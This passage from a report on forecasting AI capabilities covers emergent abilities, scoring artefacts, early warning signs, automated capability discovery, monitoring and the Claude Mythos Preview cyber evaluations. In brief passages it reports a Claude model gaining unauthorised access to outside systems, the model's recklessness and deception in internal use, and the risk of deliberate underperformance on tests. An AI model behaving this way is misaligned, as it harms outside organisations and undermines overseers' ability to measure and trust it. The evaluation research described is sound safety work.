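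Forecasters can't fit a curve to a method that doesn't exist yet, but they can quickly notice when the old curve has failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring how many models exceed the boundary and refitting it when there are more than expected.

### The record of expert forecasts

Experts can take account of planned data centres, new research and other information that a fitted line leaves out, but so far they have still underestimated benchmark scores. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that had an answer by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks,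 including the mathematics test MATH.

A later panel made a similar error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts surveyed in late 2025 predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

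The experts' forecasts may have been better than that result suggests. A reader commented under the article that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With 15 problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 percentage points. The test's problems also change over time, and the forecast question counts the best result on any set, so the result that counts is more likely to be a lucky one.

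The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon made in April and May 2026. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

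The experts' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, implies doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019. Extending the more recent doubling time of about four months would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours. The experts assumed much slower growth than in the previous two years, though they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. A panel would be easier to assess if its members stated which trend they started from and why they departed from it.

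## Abilities that appear abruptly

When scores on a task stay at zero and then rise sharply, forecasters can't predict the rise by extending the earlier trend. Researchers call abilities with this pattern emergent, and they disagree about the cause. The jump may come from the way evaluators score answers, in which case better tests of small models could reveal the ability early. If the model itself changes abruptly, evaluators need other kinds of warning.

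### The original evidence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper adds that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. That doesn't follow from the definition, because models that always fail may still get closer to success as they grow, without any change in their scores. Not all unforeseen abilities are emergent, since some can grow gradually while nobody tests for them.

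"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" charts model scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, until scores jump at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models show a similar jump, but only at 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

The threshold for arithmetic varies between models. On 14 other tasks, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different model design may explain this.

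People can also misjudge why performance stays flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

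### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right, so the earlier calculation for METR's multi-step tasks applies here. If a model gets each part right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all L parts right with probability p^L. The table shows this for a ten-part answer.

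| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of ten | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, the model gets only 1.5 more steps right out of ten on average, but its success rate on whole answers rises from 11% to 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped when they required exact answers, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models gave exact answers more often than chance. Earlier tests had been too short to detect such rare successes.

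Multiple-choice tests have a different cut-off. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model raises the probability of the right one from 45% to 55%. The mark goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. The score on a whole test jumps if many questions cross the cut-off at about the same model size. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, the jumps they were examining disappeared.

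"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules, exact matching or multiple-choice grading. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used these rules. The paper's image experiments are more convincing because they produced a jump on purpose. Small networks gradually got better at reconstructing pictures, but appeared to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off.

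### What the scoring explanation leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that real jumps are impossible. They also admit that errors are not independent, which matters for forecasting. With 90% accuracy per step, a model makes an average of one error per ten-step answer. The share of fully correct answers could then be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains one error, to 90%, if the errors all fall in a tenth of the answers. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 35%. An evaluator therefore needs to know where the errors occur as well as how many there are.

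The formula also doesn't make long answers improve more steeply than short ones. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, −ln(p), falls as a power of model size. If it halves with every tenfold increase in size, the success rate for a ten-step answer follows the same curve as for a single step when plotted against the logarithm of model size, but the model has to be about 2,000 times larger to reach any given rate. A rise from 1% to 56% takes three tenfold increases in size. Such a rise would look like a sudden jump only if each step improved faster or there were large gaps in size between the models tested. In the GPT-3 series that Schaeffer and colleagues used, the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

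Even where a finer score improves smoothly, researchers have to know before the jump which score to track. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that the loss on correct answers improved while the ordinary scores were still near chance. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what model size the ordinary scores would rise.

The format of a question can matter as much as its scoring. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became available during one model's training. The model became competent at completing sentences with these facts after 70,000 training steps, at answering ordinary multiple-choice questions about them after 99,000, and at answering negated ones only after 868,000. An evaluator who used only the negated questions would have concluded that the model learned the facts far later than it did.

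Some jumps also still appear when researchers change the scoring method. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, replaced right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score based on the model's probabilities and still saw emergence on the general-knowledge test MMLU and on CommonsenseQA.

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer score shows it growing smoothly. People using a model often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack on a computer network that fails at the ninth of ten steps doesn't reach its target. Going from 11% to 60% success is a large practical change even if every step improved gradually. Such a rise can have abrupt effects and still be predictable to a forecaster who tracks the individual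 steps.

### Variation between training runs

Scaling charts usually show one model of each size. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data with the same settings, can differ because developers start each run from random parameters and shuffle the data. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to find out how much the seed matters.

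In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some models handled the longer numbers well and others badly, with few in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

Suppose that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of training runs succeed at four increasing model sizes, and that models from successful runs score 90% while the others score zero. The average scores are 9%, 27%, 54% and 81%, with no sharp jump. A developer that trains one model of each size is most likely to see scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, but it could also find the ability in the smallest model or miss it in the largest.

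Both sides of the debate are partly right. A typical run at one model size can fail while a typical run at the next size up succeeds, so the jump between two individual models is real. But the size at which it happens depends partly on chance. Zhao and colleagues also found a minimum size below which no run learned to add the longer numbers. It was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so a chart with one run per size would place this minimum too high.

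The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a finer score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Training it repeatedly from scratch would have been too expensive, so they randomised its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and continued training each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level at 10%.

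The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text had only one cluster, so a developer watching that loss alone could not have told the two groups apart. However, a score below 25% on a four-option test means the model often failed to give a valid answer. The split therefore partly reflected whether models had learned the answer format rather than the subject matter. Randomising the last layers is also only a substitute for full retraining.

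In another experiment, 80 small six-layer models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two grammatical rules. Most then applied the correct English rule to new sentences and scored 100%, but some applied the other rule and scored zero. More capacity made the models more consistent but did not ensure that they all learned the same rule.

### Practice on the test task

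Models also differ in how much their training resembles the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define training on the test task as using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, such as by giving a model practice with similar questions. They don't consider this cheating, and unlike contamination, it doesn't require the test's own questions or answers.

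Training on the test task can still distort comparisons between models. On MMLU, newer models seem to make better use of training compute than older ones, and high scores seem to appear suddenly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after they adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same scaling law and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller size. They report that the adjustment largely removed cases of emergence, including some that the choice of scoring rule could not explain.

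Testers can compare models more fairly by giving them all the same practice before the test. If a small model then does well, the ability was within its reach, but the model might not have shown it without practice. As with the choice of harness, a regulator needs the score with practice, while a buyer who will use the model as supplied needs the score without it.

### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

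Snell and colleagues used practice to forecast. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters that scored near chance, then used the results to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would succeed from a prompt with a few worked examples. Copies of the small model saved at different points in its training gave them a range of losses from a single run. They described the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

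score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score before the ability appears, and A is the slope afterwards. The bend comes where the loss falls to E. Fine-tuning moves the bend to weaker models, which have a higher loss, and more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues modelled this shift as

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C come from the fit. In a simple case with α = 1, the bend might lie at a loss of 2.3 with 10,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 100. Extending the pattern to the 10 examples in a prompt gives 2.0. The ability should then appear without fine-tuning once pre-training reduces the loss below 2.0.

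The prediction was within 0.1 units of the true loss on all four benchmarks the researchers tried. They then left out the later copies of the small model to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

| Benchmark | Training compute at emergence, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
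| CoLA (whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is far short of the thousandfold range of OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, though that forecast covered only problems small models sometimes solved. A model with ten times the compute of its developer's last one would be outside the tested range. The GSM8K forecasts were also uneven, with one failure between two successes.

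Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a hard programming test on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted emergence at a loss about 0.15 below that model's, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no LLaMA 2 model of that size to check the forecast. By the same conversion, an error of only 0.1 in loss would put the predicted size off by a factor of nearly three.

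Nobody knows whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that require an AI agent to combine many skills. Some of the dangerous abilities that safety forecasts are meant to cover involve such tasks.

### Warning signs inside the network

An evaluator with access to a model during training can also look for internal changes that come before an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "blue" followed "seven" earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts "blue" the next time "seven" appears. Induction requires connecting each token with the one before it, which is done by a part of the network called a previous-token head. Howe measured how strongly such heads attended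 to the preceding token and used this as an early sign of induction.

He trained 30 two-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial language. They differed only in their random seeds, and they acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. They developed the early sign in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The sign came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, which is little better than detecting the jump as it happens.

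Howe calibrated the forecast on half of the runs, then predicted a 300-step interval for each of the other 15. Induction appeared within the interval every time. Always guessing the middle of the full range of times would have been wrong by up to 875 steps, so the early sign added information. Without changing the rule, Howe then tested it on new runs. The intervals were right in 10 of 10 runs with a different model width and 9 of 10 on another artificial language.

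Howe also tested the alarm on models that could not learn induction. Ten had seen no repeated sequences and five had only one layer, and none caused a false alarm. But in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, all ten models that were prevented from learning induction set it off. He removed these false alarms by also requiring that a model get slightly better at copying sequences.

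The 975-step lead wasn't stable either. It more than doubled when the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, was halved, and also when the number of examples per step was halved. Howe replaced the fixed lead with a proportional one, predicting that induction appears at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the early sign. This held in all five new runs at another learning rate, but the prediction is much less precise. If the sign appears at step 5,500, the predicted range is about 6,100 to 7,500, which covers most of the range in which the original 30 runs acquired induction.

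The early sign also appeared before the ability in public models. A copy of OLMo 2 saved after a billion training tokens had the early sign but not the ability, and a copy saved after 21 billion tokens had both. Public models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because developers publish too few saved copies and usually only one run per set-up.

Howe's single-author preprint covers small models and one named ability with a known precursor. He recorded his predictions in advance, but in his own public repository rather than with a third party. For most dangerous abilities, nobody has identified a precursor, and Howe doesn't claim that the method is ready for the largest models.

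### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator can give partial credit and report it alongside the score for the whole task. Suppose a model gets each of ten independent steps right half the time. In 100 attempts at the whole task, it has a 91% chance of failing every time, just as a model with no ability would. Marking the 1,000 individual steps would measure its accuracy per step with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. To test the later steps of a task the model always fails, the evaluator can start the model partway through, with the earlier steps completed.

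Repeating a training run with different random seeds shows whether a missing ability is out of reach at that model size or just uncommon. If one run in ten produces the ability, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is affordable only for small models. The largest model comes from a single run, and another run could turn out differently, so a developer that retrains it with the same recipe should test the new version instead of assuming that it has the same abilities.

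Before training its next model, a developer can test how close a dangerous ability is, if people have already described that ability, by fine-tuning the current model on increasing numbers of examples. If the model succeeds after only a few hundred, the ability is already available to anyone who can fine-tune it. Failure even after many examples is some evidence that the ability is further away, but the method has only been tested over about a fourfold increase in compute.

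A known precursor is worth recording throughout training, along with the results of a direct test of the ability. Before relying on the precursor as a warning, the developer should check for false alarms on small models that cannot acquire the ability, including some that have another reason to develop the precursor. The developer must repeat this check whenever the training method changes. None of these methods warns of an ability that nobody has named.

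## Searching for abilities nobody listed

Evaluators have to search for unnamed abilities without knowing what they are looking for. A repeatable success shows that a model has an ability, but no number of failures shows that it lacks one, because the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way, stopped too early or never tried the right task.

### What a run of failures rules out

When a model fails every attempt at a single named task, the failures at least limit how high its success rate could be. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the model fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. After 300 failures and no successes, the rate could still be about 1%.

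Even very rare behaviors occur regularly when a model is heavily used. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, a test with 300 attempts will miss it 99.7% of the time, but it should happen about ten times in a million uses. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Three hundred failed attempts in chemistry do not bound what the model can do in computer security. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing AI risk, argues that people cannot list all the relevant events, because nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms. An evaluator can randomly sample last month's use of a model to bound the rate of surprises in similar use, but that bound does little to predict what happens when someone sets out to do something new with the model.

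### Probing by people

In open-ended red teaming, experts try whatever they like on a model and investigate anything odd. They can recognise surprising behaviour that no scoring rule covers, but they are few, have limited time and tend to explore the fields they know.

Ordinary red teaming often has a narrower purpose, such as checking whether a model will give out information it should withhold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore rates the search for unknown risks separately. One developer's framework scored 0% on this item. It required human experts to test models, but not to look for new kinds of risk. The rating covers only the written policy, so the company's testers may do more in practice.

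Evaluators can also give a system a long project in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that such projects can give early warning of abilities that benchmarks miss, because a benchmark score partly reflects quirks of the test environment. A handful of projects can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen.

Evaluators can also reread the records of earlier tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that such a review had found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

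### Models that invent the tests

A model can propose far more tests than a team of people can. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", look for things that another model, the "subject", could or couldn't do. Each round has four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task, written as a program with instructions and a scoring rule.
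2. It checks the program for errors, tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marks agreed fairly well with the reviewers' marks, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the automatic judge was slightly too generous, and it was less reliable on tasks that people rated very difficult. This lower reliability is a serious weakness in a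 search for dangerous abilities, which often involve very difficult tasks.

One of the published successes shows how hard it is to check such tasks. GPT-4o had to describe an object from three views. Read literally, the front view shows a triangle 3 units high on top of a square 4 units high, for a total of 7 units, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no object fits both. GPT-4o answered that the object was a pyramid, and Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

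The search was also far from complete. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals still counted as new. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist instead, the search found 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, including stranger ones such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The results depend heavily on what the scientist proposes. Tasks that are new to the archive may still be familiar to people.

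All of these tasks were single exchanges of text, so the search could not find abilities that need tools or many steps. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a later system that also has a model write new tasks. The system adapts each task according to how difficult the previous version was, and sometimes asks for a completely different task to keep the search from narrowing.

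### Predicting success on untried tasks

An evaluator can cover more tasks by predicting results instead of running every test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. Ratings run from 0, meaning no demand, to a top level of 5 or more. GPT-4o used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and 15 models then answered the questions.

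A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. Unlike a score on the ECI, this value doesn't depend on which other models are in the data.

In an example from the version Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from the school mathematics test GSM8K has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model scores 90.5% on that test. On the hard section of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scores 13.3%.

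A separate program makes more precise predictions by learning from the demand ratings which questions a given model gets right. Zhou and colleagues tested it the same way Liu and colleagues tested their probes. They measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong (guessing would score 50%).

| What the program had not seen before | Correctly answered question rated higher |
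|---|---|
| The questions, but it knew the tasks | 84% |
| Whole tasks | 81% |
| Whole benchmarks | 75% |

These figures come from the 2025 version and are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks.

Predictions got worse on new benchmarks. Their score fell by 5 to 11 points for reasoning models and by 1 to 6 for the others. The larger drop is more relevant because reasoning models have since become the norm at the frontier. Zhou and colleagues suggest that predictions get worse because the twenty benchmarks contain only some of the possible combinations of demands and few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. The benchmarks also include few tasks that require acting over many steps.

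Even so, an evaluator could use this method to rate thousands of possible tasks and run only the dangerous ones that a model seems able to do. A person or another model still has to write the tasks, and the method would miss an ability that depends on something the 18 scales don't measure.

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to predict scores from even less information, a written description of the test. They collected 2,290 descriptions and scores from published papers, removed the names of the datasets, and asked GPT-5 to predict how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. Its average error was about 15 percentage points, compared with 21 to 23 for guessing the average score every time. It was better at predicting which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder.

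An error of 15 points is too large to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that succeeds 10% of the time. That error comes from predictions about two older models whose strengths many people had already described, so it may be larger for a new model. But people may not do much better. In a small trial, seven doctoral students in the field had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average.

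### Forecasting rare outputs

If evaluators can name a behaviour, they can estimate how often it will appear across far more uses than they can test. The bound of 3/n depends only on whether each attempt succeeded. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Two queries may both produce harmless answers when one has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour and the other has a one-in-a-hundred chance, which is much more worrying.

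Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. OpenAI assumed the same kind of curve for HumanEval pass rates, with training compute in place of the number of queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The values of −ln Q are then 13.8 and 9.2, a ratio of two-thirds. Two more tenfold steps, to one query in 100,000, reduce the value to 4.1, or a probability of 1.7%. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably not have shown it.

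Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In one experiment, the queries were requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful answer.

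The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, but attackers learn from what fails, so their later queries may be more effective. Jones and colleagues also checked the method only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. Most importantly for unlisted abilities, the evaluator must be able to recognise the behaviour before measuring its probability.

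### Watching a model in use

Users try more varied tasks than any evaluator, so some abilities will first appear in use. A company can start by monitoring how its own staff use the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting employees use it more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviours appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. These behaviours, such as recklessness and deception, were tendencies more than abilities, but a company could find both in the same logs.

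Monitoring for rare events can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a million uses contain ten cases of a dangerous behaviour. An automatic monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of other uses will raise nine true alarms and about a thousand false ones. People can check that many, but a billion uses would produce about a million false alarms. A monitor for abilities that nobody has named must flag anything unusual, which makes false alarms more common. Users already have the ability by the time someone confirms a case, so releasing the system to a small group first can limit the damage.

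### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on 7 April that the company gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe this ability as a step-change over earlier models and one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. They were most concerned that the model could turn the flaws it found into complete attacks.

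Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. The difference matters because ordinary programming data contain many examples of people finding and fixing security flaws. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but the company's explanation is plausible, since its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, which suggests that other abilities improved too.

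The best outside evidence is in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

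Claude Mythos Preview's three completions are weaker evidence of a jump than they seem. Claude Opus 4.6 also had about ten attempts and completed none, but if the two models were equally good and made three completions in twenty attempts, all three would come from Claude Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The rise in the average number of steps better indicates the size of the improvement.

The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still improving with more computation when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the test may have understated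 its ability.

Claude Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. About a month later, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version completed this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10. Further training may have added an ability that the April version lacked, but anyone who had relied on the earlier failure would have been wrong about the model within weeks.

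### Which search could have given warning

Anthropic's testing gave warning before public release, but only once the model existed. An earlier warning would have had to come from Claude Opus 4.6.

*How scary is Claude Mythos*, a second-hand account, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could turn a flaw it had found in the browser Firefox into a working attack about 1% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Mythos Preview. At a 1% success rate, a test of 50 attempts has a 39% chance of producing at least one success, and a test of 300 has a 95% chance. An evaluator who ran the longer test on the older model would probably have learned that it already had a weak form of the ability, a possible sign of what was coming.

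The older model's average of 16 steps in the simulated attack was a similar sign, since the model could get halfway but never finished. The evaluator couldn't have predicted from either result how large the next gain would be. The method of Jones and colleagues wouldn't have helped either, because it forecasts how the same model will behave over more queries, not what its successor will be able to do.

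Prediction from task demands might have done better. If Anthropic had measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the 18 scales, gains in reasoning and knowledge of programming should have raised its predicted success on security tasks. But nobody has shown that such predictions work for attacks with dozens of steps. Automated discovery in its 2025 form would have missed the ability because it used only single exchanges of text. A version with tools and an isolated network might have found it. A program could have checked whether each attack worked, so the search would not have depended on an unreliable judge.

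All of these warnings would have relied on people already knowing that cyber ability was worth testing. The AI Security Institute had tracked it since 2023 and found rapid improvement before April 2026. Anthropic may not have aimed for the ability, but only its size was surprising. In a field with no tests, nobody would have seen the 1% success rate or counted the 16 steps. Evaluators could have found the ability only through free exploration by experts, tasks invented by another model or unusual events in the logs.

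## Setting thresholds, safety margins and test dates

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in the simulated network attack, but that result could have prompted precautions only if someone had decided beforehand how many steps were too many. That limit is called a capability threshold. The developer also has to decide how far below the threshold to start preparing, when to test again, and what to do if a result is unclear.

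METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, requires a developer to treat a model as having a dangerous ability unless it has reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks it. The template also calls for two published scores for each danger. Below the first, the developer is confident that a model falls short of the threshold. The second is the score it would expect from a model at the threshold. If these are 30% and 70% on a cybersecurity test, a model that scores 45% may well fall short, but the test can't rule the danger out, so the developer needs stronger evidence or has to take the same precautions as if the model had the ability.

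### A cheap test before the costly ones

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, and those that give stronger evidence take more time and resources. Comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe takes days. Testing whether a model can remove a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, can take a couple of weeks or longer. In the most realistic kind, novices work through a harmless imitation of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. These studies take too many resources to repeat for every model.

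In METR's template, the developer first runs tests that take little effort, to decide which models need more demanding ones. This first stage includes ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and tests related to particular dangers. A model skips the second stage only if it scores below a set limit on every first-stage test and the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data. The template leaves the limits blank but recommends setting them well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57%, so a cautious developer might choose a limit of 40%.

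In the second stage, the developer looks for tasks that any system with the dangerous ability should be able to do. It then tries to get the model to do them, including by fine-tuning it, with as much effort as a well-equipped attacker would make. If the model still fails, that is evidence that it lacks the ability. A committee and an outside organisation review the results and decide which dangers the developer can rule out.

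A first stage that uses only a general score will miss a system that is weak overall but strong in one dangerous skill. A model trained on genetic sequences, for example, may be unable to answer history questions or write programs, yet be useful for designing a pathogen. The template's condition on biological data would catch this model, and its low-cost danger tests might catch others. But that condition would not catch a small model trained intensively on software flaws. Such a model would also score poorly on general knowledge, so only the cybersecurity test could send it to the second stage. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a new kind of input or output might make a model useful in a laboratory even if its general scores stay below the frontier.

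Small improvements can also add up unnoticed. Developers may skip in-depth tests when a new model scores only slightly above one they have already judged safe. If each of six successive models scores 4 points more than the one before, the last is 24 points above the model that the developer tested in depth. Developers can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one they tested in depth.

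### Compute, time or capability as the trigger

A developer that has passed the first stage needs a rule for when to rerun the full tests. The rule can be based on training compute, elapsed time or measured capability.

| Trigger | Known before training starts? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Better methods and data, and gains made after training |
| Elapsed time | Yes | A large jump between two test dates |
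| Measured capability | No | Abilities outside the test, and deliberate underperformance |

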